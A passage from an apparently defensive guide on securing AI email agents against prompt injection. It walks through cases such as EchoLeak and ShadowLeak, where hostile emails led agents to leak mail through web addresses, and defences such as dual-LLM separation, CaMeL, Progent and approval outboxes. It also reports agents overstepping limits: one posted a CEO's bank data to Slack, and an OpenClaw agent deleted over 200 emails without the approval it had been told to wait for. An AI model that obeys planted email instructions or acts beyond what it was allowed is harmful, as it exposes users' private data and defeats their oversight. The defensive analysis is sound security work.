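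Aim Labs, which found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft's general account of its defences, published that July, also describes how it blocked outright a different leak, which used images and was reported by the researcher Johann Rehberger, and took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

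Aim Labs has given two answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. If that setting works as described, it would have kept the hostile email from the model. But it would also exclude email from customers and suppliers, and a summariser with the same restriction would be of little use to most people.

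Copilot had another leak of this general kind a year later, in which the instructions arrived in a link that the victim had to click. Microsoft patched it in early June 2026, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*.

Even if the summary is plain text, a mail program may turn any web address in it into a clickable link, and many chat applications fetch a preview of every address in a message. Code that sends the summary by email or chat should therefore remove web addresses from the model's text first. The code can safely add a link to each original message, because it builds that link from the message's identifier and not from anything the model wrote.

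### Plugins that are harmless separately

Combining a plugin that only reads mail with one that only opens web pages allows the leak through web addresses described earlier. Neither plugin can leak mail alone, because the first can't send anything out and the second has no access to private data.

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, demonstrates such an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that gathers material for a report. The user has connected Gmail, allowed web browsing and asked for research on the day's emails. A hostile email leads the agent to find an employee's name and address in another message and open a URL containing both. The researchers' first attempts failed because the model recognised the request as malicious. They revised the email until the attack worked in every repeated test, so the early refusals would have been a poor guide to the feature's safety.

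Showing the report as plain text wouldn't have helped, because the data left while the agent was still gathering material. The request came from OpenAI's servers, where the user's employer couldn't see it. Applications often limit the sites they load images from, but Radware observed no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware what it had changed, and acknowledged the flaw on 3 September. Radware, which sells protection for agents, recommends monitoring whether an agent's actions still match the user's goal. For a summariser, leaving out the browser is a simpler and more certain remedy.

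It is hard to let a summariser browse the web without letting it leak data. Anthropic designed Claude's page-fetching function to prevent this kind of theft, and Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", admired the design. But in 2026, Willison reported in his posts on exfiltration attacks that Ayush Paul had found a hole in it.

An agent that reads email also shouldn't be able to run code. Researchers at Salt Labs got Manus, an agent with a Gmail connection, to run harmless test code from an email before its safeguards raised an alarm, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. The attack no longer works. TechRadar also cites a Menlo report in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to a web browser and 31% to messaging apps. These figures don't measure how many people had given the same agent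 two of these kinds of access.

The number of combinations grows faster than the number of plugins. An agent with n plugins has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten plugins make 45 pairs and an eleventh adds ten more. Before connecting a new plugin to an agent that reads mail, the developer should ask both what the plugin does alone and what it could do with the mail.

Such a combination can also leak private data when nobody is attacking. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* reports that in autumn 2026, Shane Mac, the chief executive of XMTP Labs, was using two agents on SpaceXAI's Grok Bot service. One, "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts. The other, "Chief of Staff", was connected to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. An employee alerted him that his account balances, the costs of a house project and his regular bills had appeared in a team channel.

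Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* reports that the finance agent had no access to Slack but could communicate with the second agent, and that other executives could see the report for about two hours. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) notes that the agents shared one cloud computer. Explanations of the error differ. Mint reports that the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and Mac wrote that the agent had handled an ambiguous instruction badly. Heute reports that nobody had asked for the post and that the second agent took the title "CFO" as a reason to use the executives' channel. Mac said the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

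The read-only permission worked, since no money moved, but it couldn't control what happened to the balances after an agent had read them. A developer should therefore treat the summary as private mail and keep it out of any folder, memory or shared computer that an agent with a chat or web plugin can read.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak private data to an attacker, and removing any one prevents that particular theft. Willison (2025) applied the idea to EchoLeak, in which the private data came from the mailbox and files, the instructions came from the hostile email, and the data left through the display of web addresses.

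Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule in *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve what the agent does.

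Any useful summariser has the first two properties of each list, because it reads private mail that strangers can write to. Both tests therefore depend on the third:

| Version of the summariser | Does it have the lethal trifecta? | Does it need supervision under the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|
| One read function, plain-text summary | No | No |
| The same, but the summary can load remote images | Yes | Yes |
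| One read function and a web browser | Yes | Yes |
| One read function and a delete function, plain-text summary | No | Yes, because deleting changes the mailbox |

The last row shows where Willison's test and Meta's rule differ. Willison's test covers only theft, so a model that can delete mail but has no way to send anything passes it, while Meta's rule also covers damage.

Neither test detects the false summary or the Gemini attack. The version in the first row passes both, yet a hostile email can still lead the user to call a fraudster. In effect, the user supplies the missing third property. Passing both tests is a reason to stop worrying about some kinds of theft, but the summary may still be false.

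The tests also depend on the developer knowing every way data can leave the system. A developer who looked only at Copilot's list of functions might have concluded that there were none. Microsoft also describes covert channels, in which an attacker learns one bit by observing whether an agent used a tool. A remote sender can observe very little when a function has fixed arguments and only reads the mailbox, but much more when the tool is a browser or a chat plugin.

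Willison has criticised the Rule of Two for treating some pairs of properties as safer than they are. An agent that reads untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. The bank incident also suggests a problem with another pair. An agent that has private data and can communicate, but never reads strangers' text, satisfies the rule and can still post the data in the wrong place by mistake.

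Some developers will object that the rule is too strict because it forbids the most useful assistants, which read mail, look things up and reply. Meta's answer is human supervision, which works only if people examine what they approve. A summariser loses little by following the rule, because it doesn't need the third property to do its job.

### Separating the model that reads from the tools

If a product needs all three properties, its developer can divide them between components. Willison proposed one way to do this, the dual-LLM pattern, in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call functions, but never receives text from strangers. A quarantined model processes that text and cannot call functions. A controller, which is ordinary code, passes material between them.

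Suppose the user asks a chat assistant to summarise today's mail:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the mail and have it summarised.
2. The controller gives the messages to the quarantined model, which returns a summary.
3. The controller stores the summary under a label such as "$SUMMARY1" and gives only the label to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display $SUMMARY1, and the controller shows the text to the user.

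A hostile email can distort the summary that the label stands for. It can't cause a function call, because only the privileged model can call functions and that model never reads the email. If the controller passed the summary itself to the privileged model, the summary could contain the attacker's instructions and the separation would fail.

Sometimes the second component needs to know something about the mail, for example to sort the entries. The reading model can then return fixed fields:

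```
category:  personal, work, newsletter, bill, security or other
due_date:  a valid date, or empty
summary:   at most 200 characters, for display only

if any field breaks these rules:
    show the sender and subject with "could not summarise"
```

A category with six possible values carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, which isn't enough for an instruction. An attacker can still make the summariser choose the wrong category, such as "newsletter" for a fraudulent invoice. A 200-character summary is long enough to contain an instruction, so code may display it but must not pass it to a model that can call functions.

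A dedicated daily summariser needs only half of this design. The timer and ordinary code described earlier can replace the privileged model, so separation adds almost no overhead.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) generalised the approach in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which Microsoft researchers helped to write. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns, including the dual LLM and map-reduce. Map-reduce processes each item in isolation and then combines the results, as the summariser does when it handles each message in its own call. If a model combines the results, the isolated calls should return only restricted values, but a summariser doesn't need a model for this step because its code can list the entries. The paper assesses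 the patterns in ten case studies, including an email and calendar assistant, but doesn't measure their effect on performance.

The dual-LLM pattern does not fully protect actions whose details come from an email. If the user asks an assistant to send a report to the address in a colleague's latest email, the privileged model can plan the steps safely, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. A hostile email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the controller would then send the report there.

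*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this gap with a system called CaMeL. The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request alone. An interpreter runs the program, calls a quarantined model to extract details, and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each function call, the interpreter checks those records against a policy. For instance, it could stop the report if the recipient's address came from a stranger's email. FIDES, a Microsoft design, also tracks the flow of information. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that such designs assume functions with clear meanings, such as "send message", so they suit a mail plugin better than an agent that clicks around a screen.

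Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle mail, payments and travel bookings while attackers try to mislead them. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. In the median case it used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as ordinary function calling, and developers pay for both. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies.

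That overhead may be justified for an assistant that acts on the contents of mail, but a read-only summariser gains little from it because it takes no action that a policy could block. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL can't stop an email from making an assistant summarise it falsely if no data goes anywhere it shouldn't.

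## Changing permissions from task to task in a general assistant

A summariser with one read function and a read-only token can't answer an email. Suppose its developer turns it into an assistant that summarises the inbox at seven in the morning and replies to emails when the user asks. At ten, the user types "Tell Priya I can make Thursday". To do this, the assistant needs a send function and a token that permits sending. But if it holds both all day, an attacker can use them through a hostile email in the seven o'clock batch.

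*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes the same dilemma. A policy that allows the functions needed for every task is too loose to block attacks, but a policy written for one task is too restrictive for others. The functions a task needs can also change while the assistant is working on it. If a user asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list that arrived by email, nobody knows which functions it will need until it has read the email.

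### Separate agents, permission requests and task policies

The developer can leave the summariser alone and build a second agent for replies. Each agent then has a fixed job, so the developer can choose its functions and scopes once. According to *Why Trust Your Agent?*, a 2026 study of agents in healthcare, dividing the work also forces developers to decide for each subtask whether sensitive data needs to reach a model at all. Developers can also give up flexibility altogether, as one of the 35 participants in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) did by replacing an adaptable agent with a "predefined workflow".

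Separate agents work less well when a request needs both of them. If the user says "read Priya's email and answer it", the reading agent has to pass information to the replying agent, and that information may include a hostile instruction from the email. The two agents that leaked a chief executive's bank balances also had separate permissions. Shi and colleagues built a system with a coordinator and six specialist agents, including one for mail and files and one for Slack. It completed slightly fewer tasks than a single agent, and attacks on it succeeded slightly less often. They think isolation between the agents probably explains both results.

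Another option is for the assistant to start with few permissions and request more when a task needs them, which the Model Context Protocol recommends, according to Xu. The assistant would connect with gmail.readonly and request gmail.send when the user first wants to reply, so the user can see what the permission is for. But if the assistant keeps gmail.send after that reply, it then has the same authority as one that requested both permissions at the start.

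A separate policy for each task avoids this. Software outside the model holds credentials for everything the assistant may ever do, but passes on only the calls that the current task's rules allow. The rules for the seven o'clock summary allow only reading, and a rule for the ten o'clock reply allows writing to Priya. The underlying credentials remain powerful, so every call has to go through the software. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested two agent programs that kept their own built-in functions for running commands, opening files and fetching web pages. The model used those functions for the sensitive action and never contacted the program that was supposed to check it.

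### Rules, default denial and the solver

Progent is a detailed example of a policy for each task. A rule names a function, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. In simplified notation, a policy might read:

```
allow  read_emails      when recent <= 20
allow  send_slack_msg   when to == "alice"
forbid delete_email
```

When the model issues a call, Progent finds the rules for that function and applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules. If no rule matches, it blocks the call, so the last line above matters only if another rule would allow deletion. Progent can respond to a blocked call by stopping the agent, asking the user or returning an error message. In the researchers' tests, it returned a message that gave the reason and repeated the user's request, so the agent could continue with the rest of the task.

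A person can't write new rules for every request, so a language model writes them. It drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of functions, before it has read any email. After each function call, a model decides, without seeing the result, whether that result might require a change to the policy. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

A hostile email can influence this proposal, so Progent checks it with ordinary software. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows, including their arguments. A proposed policy P′ is a narrowing if

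A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion if it allows even one call that P blocks. Progent applies a narrowing automatically, but an expansion needs approval.

Progent compares the two sets using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. It can't compare them call by call, because an argument such as the text of a message can take endlessly many values. For each function, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If it proves there are none, the change is a narrowing. Lowering the limit in the example from 20 emails to 10 is a narrowing. Replacing "alice" with "bob" is an expansion, even though each rule allows one recipient, because the old policy would have blocked a message to Bob.

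The set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink between approvals. This holds even if an email completely misleads the model that writes the policies.

### A Slack summary and a request to forward the inbox

In Shi and colleagues' main example, the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email by its sender and subject.

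| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | What happens to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the to-do email | An instruction to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack | Expansion: after approval, the agent may also read emails, look up Slack details and post to Slack. |
| 2 | Looks up the Slack details | The user's Slack name, "alice" | Narrowing: the agent may post only to "alice". |
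| 3 | Reads 20 recent emails | The emails, one of which asks for the inbox to go to eve@evil.com | No change, unless someone approves an expansion. |
| 4 | Tries to email the inbox to Eve | An error message | No change |
| 5 | Posts the summary to "alice" | Confirmation | No change |

At step 3, the policy-writing model may detect the attack and propose no new rule. If the email misleads it, it proposes a rule that allows "send_email". The solver classifies this rule as an expansion, which the approver can refuse. Without that rule, Progent blocks the call at step 4, and the user still gets the summary.

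The approval is the weak point. The useful expansion at step 1 and the harmful one at step 3 both come from the text of an email. The solver can show that each expansion adds permissions, but not which one the user wants. If the approver accepts both, Eve gets the inbox.

Progent also checks only tool calls, not the text inside them. The same hostile email could put a false security warning in the Slack summary, and the call that posts the summary would satisfy every rule. Shi and colleagues say that Progent's scope excludes attacks on an agent's text and attacks that use only the calls a task needs.

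### What the two benchmarks showed

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which the CaMeL researchers also used, and on Agent Security Bench (ASB). Both benchmarks test indirect prompt injection. AgentDojo combines attacks with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work (mail, calendars and files) to make 629 test cases. ASB uses ten types of agent and five templates for the attacker's text.

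With GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the policies, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. To simulate a careless user, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, so these figures don't depend on anyone noticing a suspicious request.

Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy. When the researchers kept it unchanged throughout each task, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. Allowing updates and approving all of them reduced this to 1.0%, and refusing every expansion reduced it slightly further. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, but the researchers assumed this person had strong security awareness.

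Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval, so an office assistant would probably interrupt its user rarely. But the researchers had allowed harmless read-only functions in every task, which may have reduced the number of approval requests. The figure is a share of updates, not of tasks, so it doesn't show how many requests a user would see in a day.

Most of the ASB failures involved a malicious function whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one and seemed relevant to the task. The researchers' handwritten rules stopped all the attacks, because a person who knows which functions to trust can list them.

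GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones are less vulnerable even without Progent. Against Claude Sonnet 4, which is also no longer new, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. The researchers also tried three kinds of attack aimed at the policy updates, including text that told the model to permit whatever the attacker needed. These raised the success rate only marginally, even when the updates were approved automatically.

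### Other ways to decide what a task needs

Progent relies on a model to translate a request into rules. MiniScope, a 2025 system by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, calculates permissions instead. According to Xu, it orders them by which OAuth scopes contain others and then uses an integer program, a calculation that includes or leaves out each permission so as to minimise a total cost. In general form, with M(s) for the operations that permission s authorises and c(s) for its cost, the problem is:

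minimise Σ c(s)·x(s), where x(s) is 1 or 0, so that every operation in the task belongs to M(s) for some s with x(s) = 1

The result depends on the weight given to each permission, because the calculation selects the option with the lowest total. To answer Priya, the assistant must read her message in full and send a reply. On Gmail, it could use gmail.readonly together with gmail.send, or gmail.modify alone. If each permission has a weight of 1, the calculation selects gmail.modify, because the pair totals 2. If each permission's weight is the number of methods it authorises, the pair totals 33 and gmail.modify totals 50, so the calculation selects the pair. These weights are illustrations, not MiniScope's own. Xu also notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

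The calculation takes a list of operations and determines which permissions they require. Because it can't determine which operations the user's sentence requires, an error in the list will make the permissions wrong too.

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, filter the functions at each step of a task. Before deployment, their system labels every function as low-risk or high-risk. By default, functions that only read are low-risk and functions that make lasting changes are high-risk. While the agent is running, the filter responds to the calls the model proposes:

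- If all of them are low-risk, every low-risk function stays available.
- If all of them are high-risk, only the proposed functions are available.
- If the model proposes both kinds, the filter leaves only the low-risk functions available, and the high-risk calls have to wait.

A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but none of the agent's reasoning.

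On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM let fewer attacks succeed than the benchmark's built-in defences did, and the protected agent completed more tasks than an undefended one. Betser and colleagues also report that Progent clearly reduced task completion, whereas Progent's own paper reports little or no loss. Betser and colleagues took their figures for rival systems from those systems' papers, so the disagreement may come from different versions or conditions.

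AgenTRIM's filter doesn't stop a misled model that proposes only "send email", because that function then becomes available. The judging model is the only remaining barrier, and a hostile email might influence it too, because the summary it reads draws on what earlier calls returned. The developer of a mail assistant should also check the default labels and mark any function that fetches web pages as high-risk, because even though it only reads, it can leak mail by including it in a web address.

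*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* proposes a stricter condition, under which a risky function stays hidden until a trusted source provides evidence of authorisation. The model's own proposal wouldn't count. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which covers coding agents, sets an upper limit for the whole task from a prediction made before any file contents or function results are available, so hostile text can't influence it. But a system that worked this way couldn't have predicted from the to-do request that the agent would need Slack.

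### Authority on a budget

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, October 2026) proposes a design in which an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions, can request more up to a limit set by its owner, and later returns to the baseline. A separate program, the issuer, grants each extra permission for a limited time, called a lease, and deducts from a slowly refilling budget for each minute the agent holds it. The model sees how much of the budget each option would use and can give a permission back early to stop the deductions. The paper presents a concept and an illustrative simulation, but does not test the design on real agents.

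The price rises with the power of the permission and with how close the session is to a forbidden combination of properties. In the paper's example, reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administration as 9. One forbidden combination is all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. If φ is the share of those properties that the session already has, the issuer multiplies the price by:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

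The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

In the simulation, a coding agent has to repair a program. It gets permission to read the code, adds permission to write six minutes later, and gives up both after another six minutes. This uses 93 units, whereas requesting both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240. When a hostile message then tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it, the budget limits the agent to eight private collections of code, and the ban on the third property stops it from publishing them.

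The same ban would stop the mail assistant from replying to Priya. Once it has read the inbox, its session has untrusted input and private data, so it may not send anything. Giving up the read permission doesn't lift the ban, because the session keeps both properties for as long as the text remains in the model's input. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa accept that such work needs an exception from the owner or a trusted way to pass cleaned-up material to another session.

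The central question for the elastic design is whether models respond to prices. The experiment on labels by Parkinson and colleagues, described earlier, tested part of this question. With both labels and the least-privilege instruction, the share of scenarios completed without any powerful function rose on seven of the eight models, and in the best configuration it rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. The issuer's limits hold even if the model ignores every price.

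The four systems fail in different ways when they misjudge a task:

| System | What decides what the task needs | If it allows too little | If it allows too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model writes rules, and an approver rules on expansions. | Progent blocks a useful call until someone approves an expansion. | An attacker can use any call the rules permit. |
| MiniScope | A calculation finds the permissions for a given set of operations. | A useful call lacks its permission. | The agent holds authority the task doesn't need. |
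| AgenTRIM | The agent proposes calls, and a second model judges the high-risk ones. | The second model rejects a useful call. | A harmful call goes ahead if both models are wrong. |
| Elastic least privilege | The owner sets limits, and the agent asks for authority within them. | The issuer refuses the request or refers it to the owner. | The extra authority lasts until the lease or the budget runs out. |

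### When the policy is wrong

Users often don't say exactly what they want. "Deal with this morning's mail" could mean summarising it, replying to it or deleting the newsletters. Whatever writes the policy has to choose between these meanings. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead Progent to allow more than the task needs.

Progent's solver can't catch this mistake, because it only compares each policy with the one before it. If the first policy lets the agent email anyone, the agent can send the inbox to Eve without expanding the policy. The developer can reduce the risk by writing fixed rules that apply to every task. Progent checks these first, and the model's rules can't override them. For a mail assistant, the fixed rules could forbid creating forwarding rules and permanently deleting mail, since few requests need either.

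Checking calls one at a time also doesn't limit their combined effect. A rule that allows one email to Priya allows a hundred, unless the system counts them. Surapani and colleagues describe limiting this combined effect as one of the two main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

Tighter rules also block work the user wanted. Kodathala tested a program that runs on a separate computer and checks an agent's calls, using AgentDojo's banking tasks and two current models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The program's main rule allowed payments only to known payees. Without any defence, the attack failed in all 20 trials on each model. With the rule, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% on both models, because the program blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. Kodathala says the program did more harm than good where the attack was already failing.

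One blocked payment accounts for the whole drop, so the 20 percentage points don't estimate how large a drop an allowlist causes in general. The result also covers only one well-known form of attack. Under attack, the two models still issued seven calls that served the attacker, including two password changes, and the program blocked them all. In a separate test with eight other attack scenarios, Kodathala counted a model as failing a scenario if the model made the dangerous call in any of five runs. Fable 5 resisted all eight, while Claude Opus 4.8 resisted only four. Strong results on one benchmark are therefore not a good reason to remove the checks.

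A list of approved recipients would cause the same difficulty for the mail assistant, because it would block the first reply to a new customer. Asking the user about an unfamiliar address is better than refusing outright, as long as the user doesn't approve everything by habit.

### Authority that outlives its use

A policy can be right for each call and still leave permissions available for too long. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, call this privilege creep. They count, at each step of a task, the permissions that the agent could use but doesn't need at that step. If H(t) is the set of permissions available at step t and N(t) is the set needed, the total exposure is:

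E = Σ |H(t) \ N(t)|, summed over the steps

Suppose the assistant reads a message, drafts a reply, sends it and archives the original, and that each step needs one permission. The table counts the unneeded permissions at each step:

| When the assistant has each permission | Read | Draft | Send | Archive | Total exposure | Permissions left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, without expiry | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
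| From its first use, without expiry | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Only during the step that needs it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a developer grants every permission at the start, six units of exposure come from permissions the assistant hasn't used yet and six from permissions it has finished using. Delaying the grants halves the exposure by removing the first six units, but leaves the other six.

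Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 constructed workflows of four to seven steps. The average exposure was 117.3 when the agent had every permission in its area of work, 26 when it had only the task's permissions from the start, and 13 when it got each permission at first use. In all three cases, permissions that the agent kept after it no longer needed them accounted for 13. Limiting each permission to a single step reduced the exposure to zero, but only because the researchers had specified in advance what each step needed. A real system would have to work that out.

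They also ran a small model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated mail task with the same four steps. After the assistant sent an approved message, it received a false delivery receipt containing an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The model tried to send it in all 12 runs with the attack. The second message went out in all nine runs where the permission to send was still active, and in none of the three where it had expired. Every run still completed the task. The three repetitions under each arrangement produced identical sequences of actions, so the test shows how expiry can stop such an attack but doesn't measure how often it would.

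For sending mail, a permission that ends after one use is safer than one that ends after a fixed time. With the weights in the elastic proposal, a read permission can last up to 60 minutes and a write permission up to 20. A 20-minute permission would still be valid when a false receipt arrived seconds after the approved message. A single-use permission still needs a rule about the recipient, because an attacker who changes the address before the approved message goes out needs only that one use.

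Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires, for instance when the user cancels a task. It takes time to work, because other software may have stored the token and some requests may already be on their way. Parkinson and colleagues point out that private data can leak within seconds. They recommend prohibiting actions whose misuse cannot be undone, or requiring approval for each one.

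Ordinary OAuth tokens don't provide single-use permissions, and an application with offline access can renew a token after it expires. The mail assistant's developer can keep the renewable credentials in a separate program that the model can't access. That program can use a read-only token for the morning summary and attach a sending token to a call only if the current policy allows that call.

Expiring or revoking a permission doesn't remove messages already in the model's input. If the assistant handles the ten o'clock request in the same session as the morning summary, a hostile email from the seven o'clock batch can still influence the reply to Priya. The assistant should start a new session for the reply and load only Priya's message.

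## Adding send and delete functions: approval, limits and recovery

Once the assistant has written a reply to Priya, the developer has to decide how the reply reaches her. Some plugins offer every option at once. Panaversity's tutorial *Granting Email Access* lists 19 functions in one Gmail plugin, including separate ones for saving a draft, sending immediately and permanently deleting mail. A developer who instead adds one action at a time can stop as soon as the assistant does what its users want.

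### Seven additions and the smallest function for each

The table lists the additions in order of possible harm, first for sending mail and then for removing it from the inbox.

| Addition | Smallest function that does the job | Control that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | Save text as a reply to one message. Code fills in the recipient. | The user edits the draft and sends it from the mail program. |
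| Reply within a thread | Send text to the sender of one message, with no added recipients or attachments. | The user approves each reply, and the session contains only that thread. |
| Send to known contacts | Send text to one person on a list that code supplies. | The user approves each message. The list contains only people the user has written to. |
| Send to anyone | Send text to one address. | The user approves each message and types any new address. |
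| Archive | Archive one message from today's batch. | Code sets a daily maximum and offers an "undo" button. |
| Move to trash | Move one message from today's batch to the trash. | The user approves a list once a day. Code leaves out account-security messages. |
| Delete permanently | None | The user does this in the mail program. |

The assistant can draft replies without any new permission if it shows the text in its own window and the user copies it. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on letting agents handle mail, describes someone who gives an agent read-only access to email and no internet connection. The agent could then write its proposed replies to a plain text file, so that formatting can't hide instructions. Copying is less convenient, but the token stays read-only, so it can't be used to send mail.

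A reply function prevents the model from choosing the recipient, but if an attacker started the thread, the reply goes to the attacker. Most of the protection comes from limiting what the assistant can read during the session. If it has loaded only that thread and can't search for more, a misled model can reveal little.

Archiving and trashing are easier to reverse than sending, but on Gmail both need the gmail.modify scope, which also allows sending. The program that holds the credentials must therefore reject calls to send mail when the user has allowed only archiving and trashing. Permanent deletion requires full access and gives the user almost no benefit, since Gmail deletes trashed messages after 30 days anyway.

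The program should also record the identifier and previous labels of every message it moves, so that the user can restore a whole batch with one button. A sent message cannot be recalled once it has reached its recipient.

### Holding a message until the user approves it

OWASP recommends human approval for high-impact actions, but requiring approval doesn't protect the user if the model can act without it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and to do nothing until she agreed. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. On her larger main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

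Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the failure to context compaction. When a long session fills the model's context window, the program condenses earlier text to make room, and in this case it lost Yue's instruction. The agent may have behaved well for weeks on the test inbox because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

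A limit written in ordinary code would still have applied after the compaction. If the plugin had allowed only ten deletions a day, Yue would have lost ten emails. If an agent can delete mail, the user also needs a way to stop it from another device. Google lets users disconnect an application in their account settings, which works from a phone but may not take effect immediately.

Some plugins require the model to confirm that the user has agreed. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a mail plugin whose sending functions run only if the model sets "confirmed" to true. The model should do this only after showing the user the message. The plugin's developer calls this "a speed bump and not a wall", because a misled model can set the value without the user's agreement.

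A stronger design keeps the message in an outbox that the model can't open:

```
when the model calls send_reply(message_id, text):
    entry.recipient   = sender of message_id    # from the mail provider
    entry.text        = plain_text(text)
    entry.attachments = none
    show entry to the user, with its fingerprint
    tell the model "waiting for approval"
```

when the user presses Send:
    if fingerprint(entry) differs from the one shown:  discard entry
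    send entry once, then close it
```

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the recipient, text and attachments, so changing any of these changes the code. The user sees the stored message, not the model's description of it, and the model has no function for pressing "Send". Anthropic uses a similar arrangement in Claude Duet, an agent that works while its user is away. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that the approval card shows the action, recipients and content, and that nothing the agent reads can answer the card.

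### What the user needs to see

An accurate card can still mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into "report.csv", and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

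They tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every participant judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
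| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts added a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is less certain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several files, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

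For the mail assistant, code could add two lines to the card without relying on the model's account of what it did: "You have never written to this address" and "The assistant read three other messages while writing this". The second may cause false alarms, because the model may have used nothing from those messages. Hossain and colleagues accept the same drawback in their system, which treats a new file as derived from everything that went into it.

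Even with the best screen, participants let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. A real user might see one unsafe request among hundreds of safe ones.

### Approving by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment closer to that situation, in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

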